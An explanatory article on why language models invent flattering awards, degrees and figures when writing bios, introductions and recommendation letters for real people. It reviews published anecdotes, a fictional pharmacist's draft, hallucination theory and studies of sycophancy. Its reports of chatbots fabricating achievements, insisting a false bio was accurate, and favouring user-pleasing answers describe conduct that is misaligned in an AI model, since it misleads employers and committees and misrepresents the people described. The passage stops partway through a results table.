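# Invented praise when language models write bios, introductions and recommendation letters for real people

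## What is invented praise, and what does it look like?

People ask language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write short, favourable texts about someone, such as company bios, speaker introductions and recommendation letters. Some of the drafts credit a real person with a prize, degree or result that nobody mentioned and that the person does not have. Invented praise is a flattering, checkable statement about a real person that neither the supplied material nor any reliable record supports. The subject is the person the text describes, the requester is the person who asks the model for it, and the reader is whoever relies on it, such as an employer or an admissions committee. The subject and requester are often the same person, since many people ask for their own bio.

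Many people asked ChatGPT about themselves in the months after OpenAI released it in November 2022, and some published the answers. Harrison Dupré, in *When ChatGPT Writes Bios for People, They’re Littered With Fabrications*, collected examples from the staff of the technology site Futurism. When the managing editor, Jon Christian, typed "Who is Jon Christian?", ChatGPT correctly described a journalist who covers technology and science, then added several prestigious awards he had not won and a teaching post at Columbia he did not hold. It falsely wrote that Harrison Dupré had studied physics and computer science at MIT, written "several influential books" and made the Forbes "30 under 30" list. The economist Gary Smith found one correct statement in his bio, that he was a professor at Pomona College. The false claims included consultancies for the World Bank and the International Monetary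 Fund, and a 2010 Founder's Award from Claremont Graduate University.

When the writer Bill Murray Jr., who had also received a false bio, asked this early version of ChatGPT for sources, it correctly replied that it could not browse the internet, but it also said the bio was accurate.

Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in the same early period, repeated the request many times and noticed that the errors about his education always made it more impressive. He has only a bachelor's degree, but ChatGPT usually gave him a master's from Harvard and sometimes a PhD from MIT. Both were plausible because he had taught at both universities. He called the pattern an "upgrade". When his friends tried the experiment, ChatGPT credited them with MacArthur "genius grants" they had never won, and gave several computer scientists among them Nobel prizes, although there is no Nobel in computer science.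 In *AI hallucinations*, the blogger Michael Leddy (2023) reports being falsely credited with the $100,000 Ruth Lilly Poetry Prize, a doctorate from Berkeley and two books that other people wrote.

These cases are anecdotes, and people are more likely to post a false Nobel than a dull, accurate paragraph. Even then, ChatGPT did not praise everyone. Startup Daily reported that it dismissed one journalist as relatively unknown, while it credited another, Mark Serrels of CNET, with a book he had not written. So the cases illustrate invented praise well but are poor evidence of how common it was. They are also old, and newer models make fewer such errors, though they still make some. In May 2025, for *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three popular chatbots about Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, without web search. All three gave the wrong title and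 year, and two attributed the work to Harvard or MIT instead of Carnegie Mellon.

### How a language model produces a bio

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, adds one of the likelier ones, then repeats the process. After "she is an award-winning", the word "journalist" may get a high probability whoever "she" is. The model doesn't consult a record of the person's life unless the developer has connected it to a search engine or the requester has pasted in notes.

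The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next word across an enormous amount of text, and the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve its predictions. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a Georgetown University research centre, describes this as the standard starting point for AI systems that work with language. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the text carries no labels marking statements as true or false, so the model is trained on many fluent bios with no sign of which ones are accurate.

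Preference training comes later and pushes the model towards answers that judges rate more highly. Binghamton University's *How AI Actually Works* outlines the best-known form. Human raters pick the better of two answers, a second model, called the reward model, learns to score answers as those raters would, and the developer trains the main model to earn high scores. Other versions replace the raters with an AI system, or train the main model directly on the pairs without a reward model.

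A false statement from a language model is usually called a hallucination, but researchers disagree about what the word covers. OpenAI defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements". According to *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), early researchers used the word for text that was unfaithful to a source document, and the strictest current definition covers only claims that a model makes with unwarranted confidence. For bios and letters, it works best to define a hallucination broadly, as a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. The definition needs to include unsupported statements because the reader of a letter cannot tell a lucky guess from knowledge.

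Invented praise is part of a larger problem, and the "upgrade" describes only that part. Many hallucinations about people are not flattering. They gave nearly everyone in Zuckerman's circle a spouse and two children, even those who were single, and some of the glowing biographies ended with the subject's early death.

### Four kinds of statement

A false bio usually contains some true statements. In February 2023, the writer of the language blog Wordorigins.org asked ChatGPT for his biography and published the 334-word result in *Who is the bigger liar?* (2023). It correctly named his book and his blog. It also falsely described him as an Officer of the Order of the British Empire (OBE) with a master's degree from Edinburgh, and called him a "beloved figure" in his field. Anyone judging such a text has to separate its claims first, because the book, the OBE and the word "beloved" each call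 for a different response.

A checkable claim is one that a record could show to be true or false, such as a degree, a prize or a date. Some claims in a flattering draft can't be checked this way. Those that can are of three kinds. A supported claim is backed by the requester's material or a reliable record, as the book and the blog are. An inflation exaggerates the rank or size of something real. An invented achievement is not based on any real fact.

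*Errors From ChatGPT* (Lin, 2023) includes examples of both inflation and invention. Herb Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, checked ChatGPT's account of his career claim by claim. In one sentence, ChatGPT listed him as having taught at Stanford, Berkeley and Johns Hopkins. The Berkeley claim was an inflation, because he had lectured there but never taught. The Johns Hopkins claim was an invention, because he had never held a teaching post or given a talk there. Nothing in the wording distinguished the two. Lin found the whole account plausible enough that he had to ask himself whether he had given some of the testimony it described.

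The fourth kind is evaluative praise, a favourable opinion that no record could prove or disprove. Examples include "beloved figure" and ChatGPT's description of stories by the storyteller and novelist Matthew Dicks as "engaging and often humorous". In *ChatGPT bio writes about Matthew Dicks*, Dicks liked the phrase but was fairly sure the AI had never heard him perform.

Evaluative praise belongs in these texts. Readers of a recommendation letter know that its writer is on the candidate's side, so they take "a generous colleague" as an opinion and weigh it by who the writer is and how warm such letters usually are. But they take a degree as a fact, often without checking it, and may use it to decide whether the candidate qualifies at all. Inflated facts and invented achievements both count as invented praise, and they do damage because readers don't discount factual claims as they do opinions.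 The true fact behind an inflation doesn't excuse it, and may make it worse, because a reader who checks only part of the claim will find something real.

Opinion is allowed only if somebody holds it, as Dicks noticed. A model that has never met the subject has no view of how generous a colleague she is. The phrase becomes honest when the requester, who will sign the letter, reads it and agrees with it.

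Some statements are hard to classify. ChatGPT also called Dicks's first novel "a critical and commercial success", which sounds like an opinion, but it is better to treat it as checkable because reviews and sales figures could largely settle it. Other claims have a source that is out of date. In *Why ChatGPT lies about me*, Bernoff objects to a bio that presented him as an expert on marketing and business strategy. He traces part of it to speaker bios from around 2010, when he worked at the research firm Forrester, which are no longer a reliable guide to what he does.

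The four-way split is not standard in research on hallucination, but other work makes most of the same distinctions for other purposes. *Mycelium* (2026), a survey of hallucination detection, describes one scheme that lists invented, subjective and unverifiable statements as separate errors, and another that sets aside sentences containing no checkable fact. The closest match comes from work on résumés. Takano (2026), in *Mitigating Fabrication in Multi-Stage LLM Pipelines for Hiring*, had a model rewrite ten made-up résumés to suit job advertisements and sorted the faults into five categories. Two are forms of inflation: altered claims, where a role or figure grows, and dropped qualifiers, where removing a word such as "basic" or "prototype" makes the claim stronger. A third, new claims with no basis in the original résumé, corresponds to invented achievements and was the largest category.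 A newer model, Claude Fable 5, still added or altered something in 18 of 20 rewrites, even though it was given the facts.

The boundary around inflation is blurry in practice. Takano compared an automated judge with a human one on 20 résumés. Their verdicts differed on three, in each case over whether an embellishment had gone too far and never over an invented name.

### A worked example

Dana Reyes is a fictional pharmacist. Suppose that a colleague has to introduce her at a staff event and gives a model four facts:

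- She has been at the county hospital since 2014.
- She led the 2019 move to barcode dispensing.
- She teaches one evening course at a college.
- She speaks Portuguese with patients.

Suppose also that no other record of her career supports anything beyond these notes. The model returns this draft, which is equally fictional:

> The award-winning Dana Reyes has been at the county hospital since 2014 and led the 2019 move to barcode dispensing, which cut errors by 40%. A professor and a dedicated colleague, she has spoken at national conferences.

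It reads well, and it is about the right length for someone standing at a microphone. Set against the notes, it comes apart like this:

| In the draft | In the notes | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| at the county hospital since 2014 | the same | supported claim |
| led the 2019 move to barcode dispensing | the same | supported claim |
| "cut errors by 40%" | no figures of any sort | invented achievement |
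| "award-winning" | no award | invented achievement |
| "has spoken at national conferences" | no conferences | invented achievement |
| "professor" | teaches one evening course at a college | inflation |
| "a dedicated colleague" | no opinion of her | evaluative praise |
| nothing | speaks Portuguese with patients | omitted fact |

The draft contains six checkable claims, and four of them have no support. The 40% is probably the most dangerous because it is attached to a true claim. A listener who asks the hospital about barcode dispensing will learn that Reyes did lead the project, and may then trust the number as well. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) give a nearly identical example from résumé rewriting, where "Reduced API latency by 90%" appeared in a job description that had mentioned no performance figures. They consider this kind of fabrication the hardest to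 detect afterwards, since the figure looks like any other accomplishment and only someone with the real work history can rule it out. Their automated fabrication check covered company names and job titles, so it would have missed the 90%.

"Award-winning" is a factual claim, though it easily passes for a mere compliment. Reyes has either won an award or she hasn't, and leaving out the award's name only makes the claim harder to disprove. If she had won one and forgotten to put it in the notes, the word would be true and so, by definition, not invented praise, but the model would still have had no grounds for writing it.

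"Professor" is the one arguable case. Students at some colleges call anyone who teaches them professor, and if the college had given Reyes the title of adjunct professor, a draft that used that title would be fine. But no title appears in the notes, only a course. An audience that hears "professor" will picture a full academic post, but Reyes teaches one evening a week.

The notes do not support the remaining phrase, "a dedicated colleague", either. They do not need to, because the colleague who makes the introduction has worked with Reyes and can keep or delete it.

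The missing Portuguese is a different sort of fault, since leaving out a fact adds nothing false. Indukuri and Agrawal describe rewrites that fold a person's most distinctive accomplishments into generic summaries. Their automated check found no such losses in rewrites made without safeguards, but it only counted bullet points and would miss one dropped language. The early bios contain worse examples, which omitted real achievements and added false ones. Lin had testified four times since arriving at Stanford in 2015, but ChatGPT mentioned none of that testimony and put him before two congressional committees where he had never appeared. *Who is the bigger liar?* was written by a man with a doctorate in medieval English from Toronto, which his bio left out.

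## Why do models fill gaps with achievements?

A model doesn't always fill a gap with something grander. The writer of Wordorigins.org had a real doctorate, and ChatGPT replaced it with a false master's degree. Researchers have used proofs and experiments to study why a model writes about a degree or prize it has no information on. It is harder to settle why the result so often flatters, since most of the evidence is indirect.

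### Facts that appear only once

A model can work out some facts from others, but not a birthday, because nothing in a person's name, job or home town points to the date. Unless the training text gave the date, the model has to guess. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) calls such facts arbitrary and proves that a base model, one that has only been pretrained, must get a certain share of them wrong even if every sentence in its training text is true. OpenAI's 2025 paper on hallucination, which Kalai and Vempala wrote with two colleagues, extends the proof to models that answer questions and can reply "I don't know".

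Suppose the training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthdays are mentioned only once. If you read all the statements in random order, there is a 20% chance that the last one is about a person whose birthday has not come up before. A new statement from outside the training text should be about a new person roughly as often. The model has no evidence about which of the 365 possible dates is right for that person, and 364 of them are wrong. If it states birthdays as readily as its training text does, it will be wrong about 20% of the time.

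The model may still correctly reproduce all 20 million dates it saw once. The facts that appear once matter because we can use their number to estimate how much the text left out, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

The exact bound in the OpenAI paper subtracts a few corrections:

$$\text{error rate} \geq s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

$s$ is the share of training statements whose fact appears only once, $E$ is the number of wrong answers available for each question, $N$ is the number of statements and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. With $s = 0.2$, $E = 364$, $N$ = 100 million and perfect calibration, the floor is 0.2 − 0.0055 − 0.0146, or about 18%. With only a million statements, the third term grows to 0.118 and the floor drops to about 8%, so the floor is tight only for very large collections of facts. The paper also proves that some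 calibrated model can keep its errors to about 20% with 100 million statements, so the floor in that case could not be much higher.

Calibration is how closely the confidence of statements matches how often they are true. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. Pretraining pushes a model towards calibration, since a model whose probabilities were systematically too high or too low could improve its predictions by rescaling them. But the floor on errors applies only to calibrated models. A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict ordinary text badly. For this reason, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading their result as proof that hallucination is inevitable. Later training can reduce errors but worsen calibration, and they point out that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after reinforcement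 learning.

The proof also assumes, for simplicity, that all the training statements are true, that they are independent of one another, and that questions mention people in the same proportions as the training text does. Real training text contains errors, so real models should do worse. The assumption about proportions is probably also too favorable for bios, because famous people take up much of the training text and most people who want a bio aren't famous. *Innovation* (2026) notes that one version of Kalai and Vempala's original bound becomes uninformative once the training text is large enough. They avoid this by adding an assumption that no unseen facts are far more probable than the rest.

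That assumption fits birthdays better than careers. Someone who teaches at Harvard is much more likely to have a degree from Harvard than from most other universities, so a model can do better than guessing at random. Its wrong guesses will then tend to be plausible, like the Harvard and MIT degrees that ChatGPT gave Zuckerman. This is an inference from the theory, which does not deal with careers.

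A bio also gives the model many chances to be wrong. The OpenAI paper counts a biography as an error if it contains even one falsehood. If every bio made ten independent claims, each with a 20% chance of being false, 89% of bios would contain at least one false claim. Real claims aren't independent, and many concern facts the model has seen often, so 89% only illustrates how errors add up.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and errors by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They first trained very simple models, which choose each item based only on the one before it, on 10,000 film records. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of false records the models produced rose from about 0 to about 50%. The bound allows for this slower rise because miscalibration rose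 too. They then gave larger language models extra training on biographical text, and again found fewer false statements when fewer facts appeared only once. They also deliberately made models overconfident about a few facts by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples, which cut false statements by up to 40%. So the link holds for biographical text, at least when researchers control the training data. Miao and Kearns did not check whether the false statements were flattering.

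### Tests that reward guessing

After pretraining, chatbots get a lot more training, some of it meant to stop them from inventing things. The OpenAI paper partly attributes the remaining errors to the tests developers use to compare models. Most of these tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. A model that always guesses will therefore outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, and developers who go by the scores will choose the model that guesses.

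Nine of the ten widely used benchmarks the paper examines give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives partial credit, but its rubric may still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains invented details. Search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because benchmarks still reward guessing whenever the search finds nothing useful.

Models can guess even when the user asks them not to. In May 2025, Kalai and his colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, one in June, one in January and one that could be read as March or July. All three were wrong, because his birthday is in the autumn.

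This is an argument about incentives, and the paper includes no experiment that trains two models under different scoring rules to see which one invents more. The argument also fits quiz questions better than bios, because a question about a birthday calls for a date, while a short bio can be good without mentioning a prize. Test scoring may therefore explain why a model makes up an answer when someone asks where the subject studied, but it explains less well why a model adds a prize that nobody asked about. The closest link to bios is that right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for leaving out doubtful details, so a model trained towards such tests gets little practice at omitting them, though whether this carries over to bios is a guess.

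### When a name seems familiar

Models sometimes decline to answer questions about people, and researchers have partly traced how this happens inside the model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many signals, only a few of which are active at any moment. They tested Google's Gemma 2 models with questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

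Some signals turned out to be active almost exclusively on known names, and others on unknown ones. The signal for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", a misspelling of the basketball player Michael Jordan, and to "Wilson Brown", a player who does not exist. To find out whether the signals did anything, Ferrando and colleagues turned them up and down artificially:

- When they turned up the signal for unknown names, the smaller Gemma model refused almost all of 100 questions about unknown items. It would also refuse questions about a well-known player.
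- When they removed the model's ability to produce that signal, refusals fell sharply.
- When they turned up the signal for known names, refusals fell only slightly on average, but the model now invented an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

They also found that the signal for unknown names makes later parts of the model draw less on the name, from which they would normally retrieve facts about the person. They found similar signals in Meta's Llama 3.1. The signals came from the base model but also controlled refusals in the chat version, so later training seems to have repurposed an existing signal.

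Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced it in more detail. They call the signals features. As a base model, it completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with pickleball, although it had no information about anyone of that name. In its chat form, it apologised and said it could not find a record of him. They describe roughly this sequence:

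1. A question in chat format turns on a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is about.
2. An unfamiliar name strengthens them through a separate group of "unknown name" features.
3. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, turns on "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" group.
4. With that group suppressed, features related to the topic determine the answer, which for Jordan is basketball.

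When the researchers artificially turned on the features for known names during the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess.

The mechanism can fail when the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing. Asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", one of the field's best-known papers, which he did not write. Asked for a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who worked on the study, it declined. On the Karpathy question, several "known entity" features were weakly active. When the researchers suppressed them, the "can't answer" features grew stronger, and eventually the model refused. So recognising Karpathy's name was apparently enough for the model to answer as if it knew his papers.

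This is the laboratory case closest to invented praise, because the model credited a real person with a real achievement that belonged to others. It also suggests that moderately well-known people are most at risk. A model may refuse to describe a complete unknown, and its training text covers a celebrity's career many times over. The journalists and professors who published the false bios that models wrote about them in 2022 and 2023 fall in between. Their names appear often enough to seem familiar, but their careers appear too rarely for the model to get the details right.

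That last step is an inference, because neither team asked for a bio. A bio may be harder for this mechanism to handle than a question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's refusals usually began with the first word of the answer, but a bio can start with something true and reach the gap in its third sentence, after the model has started answering. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they had to change the features by large amounts to see effects. Turning on the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model refuse the Jordan question. They conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. The models both teams studied are also old or small by current standards.

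### Facts that belong to someone else

A bio can be false even when every statement in it is true of someone. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) built AmbigBio, a set of 500 names that are each shared by several people on Wikipedia (4.6 on average). For each name, they retrieved five Wikipedia passages, which could be about different people, and told a model to write an accurate biography using only those passages.

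In a bio of Dick Hanley, a Llama 2 model gave his dates as 1936 to 1970, combining the birth year of a swimmer with the death year of a different Dick Hanley, from American football. Another bio combined three men, beginning with John Hemming, a historian and explorer of the Amazon, and ending with a namesake's physics degree from Oxford.

The usual way to score such texts misses the problem. A checker splits the bio into atomic claims, short statements that each carry one piece of information, and works out its factual precision, the share of those claims that a chosen source supports. A widely used version of this measure, called FActScore, checks each claim separately, so the Hanley bio scores 100%. Chiang and Lee's version first groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, then checks each group against one person's Wikipedia page. By that measure the Hemming bio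 drops from 100% to 71%. Human annotators scored 100 bios from each of three models both ways:

| Model | Claims checked separately | Claims checked against one person |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% |

The Llama model does better than Tulu in the first column but worse in the second because it was good at copying sentences from the passages but bad at matching them to the right person. ChatGPT's score dropped least between the columns because it usually wrote a separate bio for each person. A much larger Llama model did hardly any better than the small one when Chiang and Lee scored all 500 names automatically.

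These results do concern bios, and the models had source material in front of them, so giving a model search results doesn't by itself prevent the mistake. But the models date from 2023, and the experiment doesn't show how often newer ones merge people who share a name. Chiang and Lee also didn't sort the errors by whether they were flattering, though there is reason to expect that many were. Everyone in AmbigBio has a Wikipedia page, and people usually get one by doing something notable. If a model takes facts from a namesake's page to write about someone obscure, it will often include an achievement, although it could also include a criminal conviction.

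### Do the errors really lean towards praise?

Perhaps flattering errors only seem more common because people notice and share them more often. Suppose that a third of a model's errors about people are flattering, a third neutral and a third unflattering, and that people are three times as likely to post the flattering ones. Then 60% of the posted errors will be flattering, even though the model doesn't favor them. Anyone who collects examples of invented praise will also find only flattering errors, because they left out the rest.

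Almost any error about Zuckerman's highest degree would have raised him, because it is a bachelor's and a model would hardly give a university teacher anything lower. This weakens his "upgrades" as evidence of a tendency to praise, even though they kept coming when he repeated the request. The false degree given to the man behind Wordorigins.org was a step down from his real one. The chatbots that got Kalai's doctorate wrong changed the university but not the degree. Together, these cases fit a tendency to describe a typical academic at least as well as a tendency to praise.

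Almost nobody has won a Nobel Prize, so when a model is wrong about whether someone has, the error is almost always flattering. A model can leave out a real prize only when it describes one of the few people who have won it, and readers easily miss the omission because nothing on the page looks wrong. Models therefore appear to lean towards flattery partly because honours are rare and omissions are hard to notice.

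Selective sharing doesn't always favour praise, though. People post false Nobels because they are funny, but chatbots have also accused real people of crimes they did not commit, and such accusations can lead to lawsuits and headlines. The spouses, children and early deaths in Zuckerman's circle were common enough for people to notice them alongside the prizes. Sharing probably exaggerates the lean towards praise by an unknown amount, but it can't explain why a model would generate a false Nobel for a computer scientist.

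### Bios are mostly about accomplished people

The simplest explanation is that the models imitate the bios in their training text. People publish bios of prizewinners, professors and authors, usually to promote them, and rarely publish bios of people with ordinary jobs and no awards. A model with no information about the subject will write what such bios usually contain.

A model that imitates these texts perfectly can still flatter the people who use it, even if it has no tendency to please anyone. Suppose, for illustration, that 60% of published bios mention an award, but only 10% of the people who ask a chatbot for a bio have won one. If the model knows nothing about them individually, it will mention an award in 60 of every 100 bios. Six of those 60 people will have won one and 54 won't. Another four people will have won an award that their bio leaves out. The same effect will occur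 whenever achievements are much more common in published bios than among the people who ask for a bio.

An experiment by Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, offers some support. They added random noise to the numbers that represent the name in a question inside a Llama 2 model, then measured how much the probabilities of the words in the answer changed. The average change was 0.92 on their scale for correct answers about real things, but only 0.21 for made-up answers about things that do not exist. The invented answers hardly depended on the name, so their content must have come mostly from elsewhere, presumably from the rest of the question and the kind of text it called for. The comparison used only 12 answers of each kind, and none concerned praise.

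This explanation also accounts for errors that flattery doesn't. Many biographies mention a spouse and children, and many are about people who have died, so a model that fills in the usual parts of a biography will invent families and deaths as well as prizes. The false master's degree also fits, because a master's is common among people who write about language, and a model trying to please him would have had little reason to take away his doctorate.

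This explanation lacks direct evidence, however. To confirm it, someone would need to compare how often awards, degrees and deaths appear in a model's training bios with how often they appear in the false bios it writes. If the explanation is right, models should tend to leave out honours for very decorated people and invent them for everyone else.

### Requests that assume an achievement

Someone who asks for an introduction to "our distinguished keynote speaker" has told the model that the speaker is distinguished. A request for a recommendation letter implies that there are reasons to recommend the candidate. The model can fulfil either request as worded only by naming merits. If the requester hasn't supplied any, the model has to refuse, ask for some, write something vague or make them up. Kalai and Vempala give an extreme example of such a prompt, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named",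 which has no true continuation.

Some evidence suggests that inventing facts and going along with a mistaken request share a mechanism. *H-Neurons* (2025) identifies a small set of neurons (a model's basic computing units) whose activity predicts hallucination. When the researchers amplified these neurons, models generally became more compliant on four kinds of test, including one with questions built on false assumptions that a careful model should reject.

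A later study, *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026), confirms that such neurons can predict hallucination and that suppressing them changes a model's accuracy more than suppressing random neurons does. But other neurons are also involved. The procedure picks out representatives of larger groups of neurons that are active together, and no neuron was selected for all three sets of questions. So the link between inventing and complying may be real, but it is spread more widely through the model than the original study suggested. Both studies used general tests, so it is an inference that the same mechanism adds prizes to speaker introductions.

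The wording of the request can't fully explain the invented achievements, because Jon Christian received his false awards after typing "Who is Jon Christian?", which assumes very little about him. Assuming that the person is accomplished probably matters more in requests for letters and introductions than in plain questions. One could easily test this by asking for "a bio of X" and "an introduction for the award-winning X" for the same people and counting the false claims.

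### Preference training

If the judges in preference training favor positive text, the model may learn to write it. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user at the cost of accuracy. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after it became excessively flattering (*Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, 2026).

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out that, at low training pressure, preference training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistake if the reward model, which scores answers during training, gives higher average scores to answers that agree with the mistake than to answers that correct it. They then took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies to each that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with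 publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger batches made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others.

So reward models favoured the truth on most questions but still pushed the wrong way on a large minority. Mathematically, the push is also strongest when the model is undecided. Other things being equal, it is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the model would have agreed before the training. This product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% and about 0.02 when $p$ is 2%, so the same reward moves an undecided model about 13 times as far. If this carries over to bios, preference training should most strongly sway a model that has no firm information about whether someone won a prize.

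Newer evidence suggests that a common explanation for the bias, that human raters like flattery, is too simple. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large sets of human choices between answers. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one set, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, but the most common result in all three was a tie. The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for example because the user was right. For unverifiable claims about what users had done or made, which are fairly similar to the claims in a bio, people favoured the more agreeable answer by about 8 points in two sets and slightly favoured the less agreeable one in the third.

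Automated judges, which many developers use in place of human raters, may be a bigger problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language models acting as judges preferred sycophantic answers about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for humans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and empathy. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than a model whose judges were told to play those values down. The researchers deliberately picked values likely to cause problems, so typical instructions would probably add less.

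Across 14 models, the largest effect came from placing a matching user profile just before the question, which raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. This is relevant to people who ask for their own bio, because a chatbot that stores information about its users may place it before the request.

These experiments concern agreement with something the user has said, but someone who asks for a colleague's bio may not have expressed an opinion. Preference training could still encourage invented praise in another way. A rater who compares two bios of a stranger may prefer the one with a prize because it is more specific and reads better, and may have no quick way to find out that the prize is false. The rater would reward the invention without wanting to flatter anybody. This is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it on bios.

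For now, imitation of published bios is the best-supported explanation for why the errors tend to flatter, because it also accounts for the spouses, the deaths and the lost doctorate. Preference training and requests that assume an achievement probably add to the flattery, but nobody can yet quantify either effect for bios. The early anecdotes can't separate the effects of imitation and preference training, because ChatGPT had already been through preference training when people began asking it about themselves. Researchers could compare the two by having the base and chat versions of the same model write bios of the same thousand people, then counting the honours each version wrongly adds and wrongly leaves out. If the chat version adds more, a second test could vary who appears to be asking. If the added honours come from a tendency to please the user, there should be more of them when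 people ask for their own bios than when strangers ask about them.

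## How often do current models invent facts about real people?

When a requester supplies only a name, every claim in the bio has to come from the model's training or from a web search. Researchers who checked such claims found that anywhere from none to more than half were false, depending heavily on the model and on how well known the subject is. The standard tests count all kinds of error together, so they don't measure how often the errors flatter the subject.

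### Counting the claims in a biography

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, developed the best-known way to measure factual precision in bios. They chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages and asked three systems for a bio of each, giving nothing but the name. They scored the answers in three steps:

1. A language model splits the bio into atomic claims, and human annotators correct the split. "She is a chemist from Lyon" becomes two claims.
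2. Other annotators look for each claim in English Wikipedia and label it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
3. The researchers divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims, then average the result over all the bios the system wrote.

In symbols, for a bio $y$:

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|} \sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[C \text{ supports } a]$$

$$\text{FActScore}(M) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(M_x) \mid M_x \text{ responds}\right]$$

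$A_y$ is the list of claims in the bio, $|A_y|$ is the number of claims, and $C$ is the source, here Wikipedia. The term in the sum is 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 if it doesn't. The second line averages the scores over the requests $x$ that the model $M$ answered, so refusals don't affect the score. The draft about Dana Reyes, the fictional pharmacist, would score 2/6, or 33%, if we used her colleague's notes as the source and counted only the checkable claims.

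The scores are now history, but they give a starting point:

| System (2023) | Claims per bio | Requests declined | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 26.3 | 0.5% | 42.5% |
| ChatGPT | 34.7 | 14.2% | 58.3% |
| PerplexityAI, with web search | 40.8 | 9.3% | 71.5% |

Perplexity's score is surprisingly low, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%. Much of the shortfall came from claims that annotators marked irrelevant, often because Perplexity had copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without those claims, its precision would have been about 85%. Its citations did not help identify the errors, since 37.6% of its unsupported sentences had a citation, compared with 36.0% of its supported sentences.

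A claim marked "not supported" also isn't always false. When Min and colleagues rechecked 30 of Perplexity's unsupported claims, they found that annotators had mislabeled three and that five were opinions. The score can also be wrong in the other direction, as it was for the merged bio of Dick Hanley.

Equally precise bios can also contain different numbers of false claims. In a larger, automated comparison on 500 other people, GPT-4 was about as precise as ChatGPT but made 61 claims per bio instead of 37. At equal precision, that means about 65% more unsupported claims per bio. Human-written bios of the same people were clearly more accurate than bios from any of the twelve models.

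### Obscure people get worse bios

Min and colleagues also grouped the 183 people by how often they appear in the kind of text that models train on. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the people mentioned most often to 16% for those mentioned least. Perplexity, which uses search, also lost half its precision between the same groups, perhaps because there is less to find about obscure people.

Even the least-known people in this sample had a Wikipedia page. Most pharmacists, middle managers and graduate students don't, so the 16% isn't the worst case. A model may decline to write a bio for one of them, but if it writes one, it has even less to draw on than ChatGPT had for the least-known people in the sample.

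Obscurity doesn't explain every error. In *HALOGEN*, Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues (2025) tested 14 older models on nine kinds of task. One task asked whether any US senator from a given state had attended a given college. The correct answer was always no, but models sometimes said yes and attributed the college to a senator who had never attended it. The researchers searched collections of training text and often found the senator's real education there. So a model can get a person's education wrong even when the correct information was available to learn, at least when the question suggests a wrong answer.

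### One researcher, 33 models

The most detailed recent test of bios has only one subject. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026), a software engineering researcher at KTH in Stockholm, sent the request "biography of Martin Monperrus" to models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several other developers between April 2025 and February 2026. He checked every answer himself. He knows of nobody else with his name, so a model could not have confused him with a namesake. He used the developers' APIs rather than their chat apps, so the models probably answered without web search.

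His full table lists 33 models:

| False claims | Number of models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
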